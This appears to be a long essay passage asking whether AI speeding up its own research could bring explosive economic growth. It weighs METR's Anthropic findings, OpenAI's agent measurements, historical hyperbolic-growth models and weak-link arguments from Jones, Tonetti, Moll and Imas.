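AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, so researchers can start to look for this feedback. The most detailed evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave METR's staff access to internal data for eleven weeks and let them interview about fifteen employees.

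METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The published evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many tests of AI ability into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

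The evidence for faster progress is fairly good, but what is causing it is less clear. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that increase separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. A rough calculation with Greenblatt's weights supports this. If effective labour and research compute grow in step, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%. Even if one credits AI with the extra compute because AI led the company to buy it, the distinction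 matters for any forecast, since software can't double a company's supply of chips every few months.

Changes in training methods can also speed up progress. The research group Epoch AI studied "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On three of the four measures it examined, it found a jump in performance and a trend two to three times as fast for these models, while the fourth showed no acceleration. Companies introduced the first reasoning models during METR's baseline period, so the switch to them can't easily explain a speed-up after October 2025. But it is a recent example of progress speeding up for reasons other than AI doing the research.

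Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore cannot check the finding that bears most directly on λ and β. Mowshowitz also accepts that public models alone would support a different reading, in which progress jumped once and its pace otherwise did not change. Even so, the result surprised some well-informed people, including Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

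OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also measured how its own staff work and found that its AI agents (programs that work through a task on their own) ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures running time, and an agent can run all day without discovering anything.

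In the November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The results were uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed at about 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

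If all tasks took equally long and agents did 46% of them without supervision, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the same staff could finish their work at most 1 ÷ 0.54, or 1.85, times as fast. In practice, people also have to check the agents' work. At a success rate of 90%, the limit would be tenfold, so automating the last tasks speeds up the work far more than automating the first. OpenAI warned in September that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measurements, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. It also said that people still choose the priorities and judge the results.

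None of these figures shows that λ exceeds β. A large increase in research effort speeds up progress for a while whatever the values of the exponents, as in the example of 640 million virtual researchers. Better evidence would be a series of doublings that each took less time than the last without a matching increase in chips, money and staff. METR's comparison covers only about one year of faster progress, and Anthropic probably also increased its research compute during that year.

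The measurements also concern AI software, and the rest of the economy may not speed up with it. Aghion, Jones and Jones consider an AI that improves its own intelligence explosively. If production still requires physical work, the direct effect on output may be modest. The explosion would spread to the whole economy if the AI could also invent much better ways to do physical work, but not if the laws of nature firmly limit how productive that work can become.

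Trammell and Korinek found no sign in data up to 2025 that economic growth was speeding up. They add that this is only weak evidence against an explosion that starts in research, because most of it could take place inside a few companies before it had much effect on GDP.

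## Does the long record of growth point to an acceleration?

Christiano's third argument for an acceleration is based on about ten thousand years of growth, a far longer period than recent GDP figures cover. Using estimates by the economist Bradford DeLong, Christiano wrote that world output took more than 1,500 years to double around ten thousand years ago, about 150 years in the 17th century and about 15 in the 20th. Annual growth rose from under 0.05% to about 0.5% and then to almost 5%. Another tenfold increase would cut the doubling time to 18 months.

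Christiano concluded only that much faster growth should not surprise us. He did not think extending the trend gives a robust or even meaningful forecast. But he argued that people who reject faster growth because it seems weird are relying on their experience of the late 20th century, which is not typical of history. He acknowledged that growth had fallen behind the trend for about fifty years, and thought this might be a temporary pause like earlier ones.

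Nobody measured output in 8000 BCE, so DeLong estimated early incomes from population growth, using a relationship between the two that held from the early 19th century to the Second World War. He also added a fourfold rise in output between 1800 and 2000 to allow for new and better products, but made no such allowance for earlier centuries. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, rejected both steps. The second makes little difference here, because a factor of four spread evenly over two centuries adds 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Without it, a doubling time of 15 years becomes about 18.

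### The doomsday formula

The most famous attempt to extend the trend became a standard warning against doing so. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper in the journal *Science*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They found that a simple formula matched these estimates to within about 7%:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

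The denominator shrinks to zero late in 2026, so the predicted population goes to infinity. The full title gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, which was von Foerster's birthday. The authors chose the day as a joke but calculated the year, with a margin of error of 5.5 years.

For 1960, 66.87^0.99 is 64.1, and the formula gives 2.8 billion people. For 2025, 1.87^0.99 is 1.86, and it gives 96 billion.

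| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | about 8 billion |

According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, when the formula implied only 1.7%. Growth then fell by half, while the formula implied a rise to 3.7% in 2000 and above 50% in 2025. Even so, forty years after the formula was published, the population it predicted was only about an eighth too high. A hyperbola can therefore fit the size of a quantity fairly well for decades after the quantity's growth rate has started to fall instead of rise.

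### More people, more ideas

Biologists usually assume that the members of a growing population compete for food, so growth slows as their number rises. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that in a species that can communicate, growth may speed up as the population rises. People can form coalitions against nature, and larger coalitions may do better.

Economists have a more specific explanation. Simon Kuznets pointed out, also in 1960, that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use. For most of history, better farming led mainly to more people, while income per person stayed close to subsistence. The larger population then had more ideas, which increased food production and allowed the population to grow further.

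If ideas arrive in proportion to the number of people, the growth rate of the population is proportional to its size. Rounding the exponent 0.99 up to 1, the doomsday formula becomes

growth rate = population ÷ 179 billion

A population of one billion then grows by 0.56% a year, and a population of two billion by 1.1%. Growing from one billion to two takes 90 years and growing from two billion to four takes 45, the same pattern as in Christiano's story about automated research.

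In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested this explanation on population estimates that go back a million years. He compared the growth rate between each pair of dates with the population at the start, using a formula in which the growth rate is proportional to population^B. The theory predicts B = 1, while B = 0 would mean exponential growth. Roodman cites two of Kremer's estimates of B, 1.03 and 1.22, which are both close to the prediction.

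Falling birth rates broke the last link in the loop. Women had five children on average in the early 1950s and two and a half in the late 2010s, even though the world had become much richer. One explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for some mechanism to bring families down to just above two children, and thought it would be extraordinarily hard to build, but most of the decline happened without one.

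AI could restore the loop if extra output paid for machine researchers instead of children. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an AI workforce expanded in this way would bring back the increasing returns behind past accelerations. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes several such loops and suggests that they could make social change 10 or even 100 times faster.

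History only partly supports this argument. It suggests that growth can accelerate when higher output produces more inventors, who then increase output further. But those inventors were people, who take about twenty years to raise, and population data cannot be used to estimate the cost or research ability of machines doing the same work. The record also does not indicate when machines will be good enough to sustain this feedback loop, or how fast it would then run.

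### One accelerating curve

Roodman, who worked for what is now Coefficient Giving, fitted the most careful version of a single curve. He used world output instead of population, with 36 estimates between 10,000 BCE and 2019. The first is $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars, which is simply four million people living on $400 a year each. The last is $73.6 trillion. His formula is roughly

growth rate = s × output^B + d + random shocks

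Here s and d are constants, and d allows for wear and loss. The random shocks are the main technical advance. Earlier researchers fitted a smooth curve and treated departures from it as separate errors. In Roodman's model, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, so one bad shock can delay everything that follows.

He estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Output rose 46,000-fold over the period, so its growth rate should have risen by a factor of 46,000^0.55, or about 370. That is close to the factor of about 300 in Christiano's graph, where the doubling time falls from 8,000 years to 25.

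Roodman then simulated 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. When he started them from 2019 instead, the median year in which output reached infinity was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. He does not take this literally, since infinite output conflicts with the laws of physics.

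Errors in the ancient figures don't affect the date much. Raising or lowering the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by less, moves it only to 2043 or 2050. The choice of what to measure matters much more. Population alone gives a median year of 2175. With output per person, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, so a single curve clearly doesn't describe how incomes grew.

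Even for total output, the curve fails one of Roodman's own tests. If the shocks were independent, surprisingly high and low values should occur in random order. Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700 and found that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its predictions. He did the same for 1870 and 1913, using all earlier data each time, and output was again above the 90th percentile. All four values since 1990 were low relative to the model's predictions. The Industrial Revolution was therefore more abrupt than the curve predicts, and recent growth has been slower.

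Roodman concludes that an economy in which people, equipment and technology all depend on output is inherently unstable, and that the instability can lead to decline as well as growth. In one simulation he added natural resources that production gradually destroys. Output took off as before, then collapsed to nearly nothing once the resources ran out.

### A series of jumps

The same history also looks like a few long periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. Hanson fitted three such periods to a version of DeLong's data that starts two million years ago, in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000).

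| Phase | Doubling time | Year it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The average error for the phases was 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. This comparison makes the phases look better than they should, because they need eight adjustable numbers and a simple hyperbola needs two or three. A version with four phases and doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years fitted almost equally well, so we can't tell from the data how many phases there were.

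The industrial doubling time also looks wrong, because it implies growth of almost 12% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Hanson accounted for this by arguing that the transition from farming to industry was slow and would be only half complete in 2020. If so, world growth should have been rising in the early 21st century, but it was not.

Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 140 times faster at the second. After another jump of similar size, the economy would double about every two weeks. Hanson called this estimate remarkably precise, but it is precise only because he divided history into three phases. With four phases, past jumps imply a new doubling time between 18 days and four years. He thought the next jump might come within a century.

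Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, combined the two ideas. Yakovenko, a physicist, fitted population data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that no single curve works for the whole period. At first the population doubled about every 1,900 years, and from 3000 BCE growth slowly accelerated. If that slow acceleration had continued, there would be 0.8 billion people today. Around 1700 the population switched to a hyperbola about four times as steep, which Yakovenko attributes to industry and fossil fuels:

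population = 263 billion ÷ (2030 − year)

Yakovenko's date for infinity is only a few years later than von Foerster's, even with 65 more years of data. The similarity is less impressive than it seems, because the population has fallen below this curve since 2000. Yakovenko replaced the denominator with √((2030 − year)² + 32²), which never reaches zero. The revised formula predicts that the population will peak at 8.23 billion in 2030, about half a century before the peak the United Nations expects.

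The new formula fits the past well but is a poor forecast. Its curve is symmetrical, so it predicts that the population will fall about as fast as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062, an average loss of 75 million people a year. About 60 million people now die each year, so a loss that large would require births to almost stop even if deaths rose considerably. Yakovenko admits that the peak could come a decade or two later.

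His break around 1700 is more useful evidence than the smooth curve before it. The break matches Roodman's finding that the Industrial Revolution was unusually abrupt, while the curve relies on a database that, in Roodman's view, mostly fills the gaps between older estimates without adding new information.

### How reliable are the ancient numbers?

All these curves depend on figures for periods that left almost no records. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Archaeologists have better data for some regions from radiocarbon dates, and Garfinkel thinks a hyperbola fits these data slightly worse than other patterns do. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are useless for this purpose.

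Garfinkel also estimated B from population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. This excludes Kremer's value of about 1 but includes zero, which would mean ordinary exponential growth. Roodman replied below Garfinkel's post that any value above zero, not just 1, makes growth reach infinity in finite time. His own estimate for population is about 0.5, at the upper edge of Garfinkel's range. The data before 1700 are therefore consistent with both steady growth and a mild acceleration.

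In the same discussion, Christiano gave an example of how much can depend on the population estimate for the year 0. Suppose the population grew fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate since 10,000 BCE, it would have multiplied 13,000-fold before the year 0. It clearly didn't, so growth must have accelerated. But if the population in the year 0 was larger than historians think, and only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of 100. The usual estimates, about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE and perhaps 200 million in the year 0, give a factor of 50, so most of the evidence for an acceleration before 1500 would be gone.

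Christiano provisionally accepted that the data for this period are too noisy to use. He still thought a continuous acceleration was more likely than separate jumps, because growth has clearly sped up over longer periods and after 1500, where the data are better.

Garfinkel thinks the Industrial Revolution may have been a single event with its own causes. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading crops and keeping more animals, while industrial societies had fossil fuels, mass education, modern finance and organised research. He cites the historian Robert Allen, who argues that inventing labour-saving machines became profitable in England because a trade boom had made wages unusually high and coal was unusually cheap. Even the population growth after 1500 may owe much to the one-time introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas to Europe and Asia.

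Christiano objected that a long list of differences doesn't explain a sudden change. If the causes were independent, they would have arrived at different times and produced gradual growth. Garfinkel answered that the causes may have triggered one another, though he finds the existing explanations of how this happened unsatisfying. He concluded that the two views are about equally plausible. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how far to trust a simple formula over historians' complicated accounts.

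If Garfinkel is right, the record contains no trend to extend into this century. But it still contains at least one large and lasting increase in growth, which is enough to support Christiano's modest conclusion.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

The hyperbola fits worst in the period with the best data. A commenter on *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post by Christiano, points out that the world economy grew by about 6% a year in 1965 and has doubled three times since, yet now grows by only about 3.5%. The commenter sees no precedent for this in economic history and suggests that growth may have peaked for good. With B = 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate, to about 19% a year.

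The slowdown also affects Roodman's date. On a hyperbola, the current growth rate determines how many years are left:

growth rate = 1 ÷ (B × years left)

In 2019, 28 years before 2047, the economy should have been growing by 1 ÷ (0.55 × 28), or 6.5% a year. But output had taken 19 years to double, which is about 3.7% a year. Starting from that rate, the formula puts the date about 50 years away, around 2070, and the date will keep moving later if growth keeps falling.

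Hanson's phases don't explain the slowdown either, since his industrial phase should still have been gaining strength. The population loop explains it better. World population growth peaked in 1968, at about the time economic growth did, and the number of potential inventors has risen more slowly since. If growth slowed because extra output stopped producing extra people, sixty years of slower growth are weak evidence about an economy that can build AI researchers.

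The loop does not fully explain growth. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, even though the country's population growth fell from 2.9% a year to 0.7%. Roodman notes that economists find accelerating growth easier to explain than this steady growth.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| One accelerating curve (Roodman) | Growth rises as the economy gets larger and becomes explosive between about 2040 and the 2060s, depending on the starting rate |
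| Separate phases (Hanson) | Growth changes little until a new phase takes over, after which output doubles in weeks, months or a few years |
| A population peak (Yakovenko) | Population falls after about 2030; the formula gives no forecast for output |
| A single industrial transition (Garfinkel) | The past gives little reason to expect another acceleration |
| A broken population loop | Growth stays slow until machines can do the work of the missing researchers |

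Only Roodman's curve gives a date that does not depend on some new development, but recent data also contradict it more directly than the other readings. Hanson's phases give a rough base rate. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and eight times under farming, so a new phase has arrived about once every eight doublings. At 3.5% growth, output doubles every 20 years, which would make the chance of a new phase about one in eight every two decades. This estimate is weak because it rests on only two transitions, but it is far from zero.

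The readings also differ in how much warning we would get. On Roodman's curve, world growth should already be rising. Hanson expected a new phase to exist on a small scale well before it affected total growth. If an automated sector makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%, total growth is 3.1% at first, 5.6% after five years and 45% after ten.

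## What could keep growth slow even if machines become very capable?

An automated sector that doubles every year can dominate growth within a decade only if its output keeps most of its value as the quantity grows. Many growth economists doubt that it would. When one kind of output becomes abundant, people usually pay less for it, and total output comes to depend on whatever is still scarce. These economists call a scarce task a weak link if nobody can skip it or make up for it by doing more of something else. Their standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because its rubber seals, called O-rings, leaked in the cold, a failure that better engines would not have prevented.

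### What free software would be worth

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. Charles Jones, whose formula for research appeared earlier, estimates in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that an unlimited supply of free software would make Americans just 2% richer. If a team's projects each take 100 hours, two of which go into software, then cutting the software time to zero leaves 98 hours per project. The team can then complete 100 ÷ 98, or about 1.02, times as many projects, and further improvements in software add nothing.

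The example corresponds to an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give the general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity between tasks | Software (2% of GDP) | All cognitive work (33%) | Almost everything (95%) |
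|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | × 3.6 |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | × 20 |
| 0.75 | +6% | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work earns half of all labour income, which makes it a third of GDP here. At an elasticity of one or more, any of these changes would produce an unlimited gain. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports another of Jones's calculations, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19%. The formula gives that result at an elasticity of 0.2.

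Each of these gains happens only once. If a 19% gain arrives over twenty years, growth is about 0.9 percentage points higher during those years and then returns to its old rate.

The formula probably understates the gain, though, because it assumes the rest of the economy stays the same. People who lose their cognitive work could move to other tasks. If they and their equipment were just as productive there, the exponent would be 1 ÷ (1 − σ), and the gain would be 78% instead of 19%. Spread over twenty years, that would add almost three percentage points to annual growth, which is large by historical standards but far from explosive.

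Computers provide the best evidence for a low elasticity between tasks. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If tasks were gross substitutes, that share should have risen. Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3 and cite estimates of 0.3 to 0.7 for the elasticity between capital and labour, which in their model is an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks. These estimates come from fairly ordinary changes in prices and wages. The table's last column shows how sensitive the results are to the exact elasticity once machines do nearly everything.

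### Growth with a few human tasks left

*Challenger* had one bad part, but an economy has many weak links and people keep removing them. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* models this with a long list of essential tasks. Machines do a share b of them and people do the rest. With K units of capital, L workers and an elasticity of 0.5, output is

1 ÷ (b² ÷ K + (1 − b)² ÷ L)

Automating a task spreads the machines over more tasks and concentrates the workers on fewer. The table starts with two units of capital per worker and half of all tasks automated.

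| Tasks automated | Capital per worker | Output (start = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 50% | 20 | 1.4 | 95% |
| 76% | 20 | 4.3 | 67% |
| 100% | 20 | 7.5 | 0% |

Ten times as many machines doing the same tasks raise output by only 43%, and most of the income goes to workers. The economist William Baumol described this effect in 1967 and called it the "cost disease". Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, shrink as a share of GDP, while those that improve slowly make up more of it. Automating more tasks counteracts this effect. The two effects can balance if people automate a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Growth is then steady, and workers keep about two thirds of income even as the number of human tasks shrinks towards zero. The model can therefore explain why growth did not speed up during a century and a half of automation.

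In this model, growth can explode only when machines take over the last essential task. Output is then proportional to capital, as in the robot economy with machines that make machines. As long as people do any of the tasks, output cannot exceed L ÷ (1 − b)², however many machines there are.

But that ceiling can be very high. With 95% of tasks automated, it is 150 times the starting level, and an economy that grew by 20% a year for twenty years would reach only a quarter of that. At an elasticity of 0.3, the ceiling is about 30 times the starting level. A few tasks that can't be automated would therefore prevent unlimited growth but could still allow decades of very fast growth. The more urgent question is how quickly the other tasks can be automated.

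### What past automation suggests about the pace

Nobody keeps official statistics on the share of tasks that machines do, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list essential tasks in each industry and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated them. For American private business, the automated share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks switched to machines each year.

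At an elasticity of 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks at this rate raises their effective productivity by 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or 2.4% a year. That accounts for all of the measured 2.3% rise, without people getting better at the tasks they kept or any other source of progress. Machines improved at their own tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. The benefit of automation therefore came mainly from moving work from people to machines, which improve faster.

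Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones. At least 87% of later growth in total factor productivity would have disappeared. Capital's share of income, which actually rose to 42%, would have fallen to almost nothing, because improving machines would have kept making the tasks they already did cheaper.

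At an elasticity of 0.1, the 87% falls to 57%, which is still most of the growth. The ChatGPT estimates are a bigger worry. If the true rate of automation was half the estimated rate, the machines' lead would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. In the January version of the paper, they called the use of ChatGPT the weak link in their results. They also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

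The projections add a feedback loop in which output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks. If automation continues as it has in business generally, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. Over the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether machines eventually do everything or people keep 3% of the tasks forever.

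In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030, approaches 10% by 2040 and becomes infinite around 2060, unless people always have to do some essential tasks. In Jones's newer slides, from May 2026, growth in this case reaches 13% by 2040. But the simulation starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the economy as a whole isn't on this path yet.

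Whether growth explodes in the model depends on a measure of increasing returns, which is roughly

(0.5% + 1.43 × automation rate) ÷ 3%

Growth explodes if the result is above one. The historical automation rate of 1.7% gives 0.98, while the computer industry's rate of about 4% gives 2.1. The threshold is an automation rate of 1.75%, so the slow simulation is almost exactly on it. (The full model gives 0.95, which implies that growth would settle at 19% a year after a very long time.) Estimates from ChatGPT are far too imprecise to show which side of the threshold the economy is on. A more robust result is that growth takes decades to explode even when the automation rate is well above the threshold.

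### Has AI changed the pace already?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks the historical accounting is reasonable but doubts it will change any optimist's mind. Coey was replying to the January version, in which output by 2040 was only 4% higher than under constant growth. One objection is that a model fitted to decades of past data can't reflect what AI has done in the last three to five years. AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose better experiments, which would change the exponents that describe research.

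Coey also notes that, in the model, every new idea improves all machines in the same way. Real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. Their incentive to do so could be enormous: if people did only 5% of tasks but still earned two thirds of all income, an average human task would cost 38 times as much as an average automated one. However, care and teaching have been expensive for a long time, and companies have not yet automated them. The historical rate of 1.7% already includes whatever effect this incentive had.

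Coey also suggests treating digital workers as a separate input that companies can multiply by investing. This would change the results only if digital workers were better than ordinary machines at the remaining human tasks or multiplied faster, because the model already allows capital to replace a person completely in any task. Coey's proposal that people and machines might do bottleneck tasks together departs further from the model, since people would then no longer improve so slowly. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building them.

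The blog Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. It predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti would agree about the elasticity, because output in their model also becomes proportional to capital when machines take over the last human task. They differ from the blog on timing, since the blog reads their slow simulation as putting human-level general labour in the 2040s or later.

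The blog's main evidence is that AI systems have been completing longer and longer computer tasks, a trend the blog predicts will carry over to physical work. It also says that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect of recent AI. Both are fair reasons to expect automation to speed up, but neither establishes that it will be complete by 2030. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than twenty years after driverless cars competed in a 2005 race organised by the American defence agency DARPA.

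The same post argues more convincingly that some tasks may resist automation without holding back industry. Jones and Tonetti's examples of lasting human work include running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through the night. Robots can build more factories without either kind of work. In the model, every task is essential to total output, so it can't represent an economy in which physical production doubles every year while human services barely improve. GDP might grow slowly in such an economy, much as Binder expected, but industrial and military power would grow quickly.

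### What double-digit growth would require

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI abilities are exploding but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest first asking how much richer we will be in 15 years. Growth of 4.7% a year would double the economy in that time, while 16.6% a year would make it ten times as large, and a hundred times as large after 30 years. They call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

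In their view, double-digit growth requires five things at once: automation must be fast and economy-wide; people must keep spending heavily on whatever gets automated; someone must buy the output and firms must invest to produce it; AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy economic value; and AI must make technology grow explosively by automating research.

According to Jones and Tonetti's formula, output per person could grow 10% a year without full automation, but machines would have to take over about 7% of the remaining human tasks each year, or half of them within a decade. That is four times the historical rate and well above the 4.2% measured in the computer industry, the fastest-automating industry in their study. Investment would also have to keep up.

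A laboratory breakthrough alone would not produce rapid growth. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no milestone AI companies could reach in the lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. Tawil describes a camp of "patient" observers who expect unreliable systems and the difficulty of reorganising companies to slow adoption considerably. Electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. Others expect adoption to be relatively seamless, with new businesses built around AI competing against older ones. That would avoid the delay of persuading existing firms to change, but new firms would still need premises, permits and customers.

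Messy jobs are another reason for delay. Owens (2026), in *Take the messy job*, reports on a book by three economists who expect messy work to withstand AI better than difficult work. A job is messy if its tasks are hard to separate or specify. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent* explains that tasks within a job can be substitutes, complements or bottlenecks, so the effect of automating some of them depends on how they fit together. Jones gives the example of radiologists. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that we should stop training them, but there are more of them today, because they do much more than read scans. However, messiness depends partly on how firms organise work, and they can reorganise it once doing so is profitable enough.

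Weak links most directly threaten the assumption that people will keep spending on automated goods. Suppose half of all spending goes to automated goods, whose output grows by 20% a year, and half to human services, whose output grows by 1%. Suppose also that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5.

| Year | Share of spending on automated goods | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
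| 0 | 50% | 10.5% |
| 10 | 15% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 3% | 1.6% |

The automated half of the economy never slows down, but its output becomes so cheap that its growth adds little to overall growth. Overall growth could stay high only if more services kept being automated.

Machines may never supply some services because customers want a person to provide them. AEI's *The end of work* argues that richer societies tend to demand more experiences and personal relationships, even if robots become near-perfect substitutes for workers. How much this slows growth depends on the elasticity of substitution between human services and other goods. In Hanson's model, where it is one, a modest demand for human service lengthened the economy's doubling time only from 18 to 27 months. With an elasticity below one, growth would eventually fall to the rate at which human services improve. Scarce land and materials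 limit growth in the same way.

Cyberattacks could do more damage than most growth models allow for. Jones warns that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring its dangers forward, because breaking a single link can cause large losses. If an essential service makes up 2% of GDP, again with an elasticity of 0.5, an unlimited supply of it would raise output by 2%, but losing 90% of it would reduce output by 15%, and losing 99% would reduce output by two thirds. If hackers shut down the payment system, the loss could therefore far exceed the system's normal share of the economy.

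But such a loss would usually be temporary. A single attack could ruin one year's growth, and the recovery might even look like a boom. (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the terms of a wager Moll has made, excludes such rebounds by measuring growth from the previous peak.) To keep growth low for a decade, attackers would have to stay ahead of AI-assisted defenders year after year, or make people too afraid to connect AI to anything important. Fast growth therefore doesn't require a complete absence of cyber incidents.

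Rapid economic growth does not strictly require explosive technology growth either. A robot economy with fixed technology can grow by 20% a year or more if its machines copy themselves quickly enough, and Moll and Imas themselves say a textbook model produces a short-term explosion once capital replaces labour. Automated research matters more if automation is incomplete, because better technology would then have to compensate for the remaining weak links. So far the measured acceleration is in AI software, while the returns to research in the economy as a whole appear too low for an explosion.

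The list's most convincing point is that AI ability alone isn't enough for fast growth. If each of the five conditions had an independent 70% chance of holding, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, because AI good enough to automate most work would also help with research and cyber defence. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* adds that the further economists take a model from what it was designed to explain, the less they can trust its simplifications. That is a problem both for models of explosive growth and for a weak-link model fitted to an economy in which machines have never been able to do most human work.

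### Could automation shrink the economy?

The remaining condition is that someone buys the output. Imas's *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners, each of whom wants at most 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When automatic nets replace the fishers, the fishers move to the coconut groves and may even be better off, because fish is cheap. When an automatic harvester replaces the coconut pickers too, the workers earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

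Imas turns this into a short calculation. Workers spend 90% of any extra income and owners spend 20%. Workers receive 60% of income, so people spend 62 cents of an average extra dollar. In addition, they buy 38 units whatever their income. Output equals spending:

Before: 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100

AI then cuts the labour share to 5% and lowers prices by 30%. People now spend only 23.5 cents of each extra dollar, and the cheaper prices raise basic purchases merely to 40 units:

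After: 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) = 52

The economy could produce far more than before, but actual output falls by almost half.

The fall in output depends mostly on setting basic purchases at 40 units. If they roughly doubled, to 76.5 units, output would not fall at all. At 40 units, output would shrink as soon as the labour share fell below 57%, which makes the example's economy implausibly fragile. Imas doubts that people would be so easily satisfied. Earlier generations did not imagine air conditioning or video games, and wealthy owners might spend a great deal on things like life extension.

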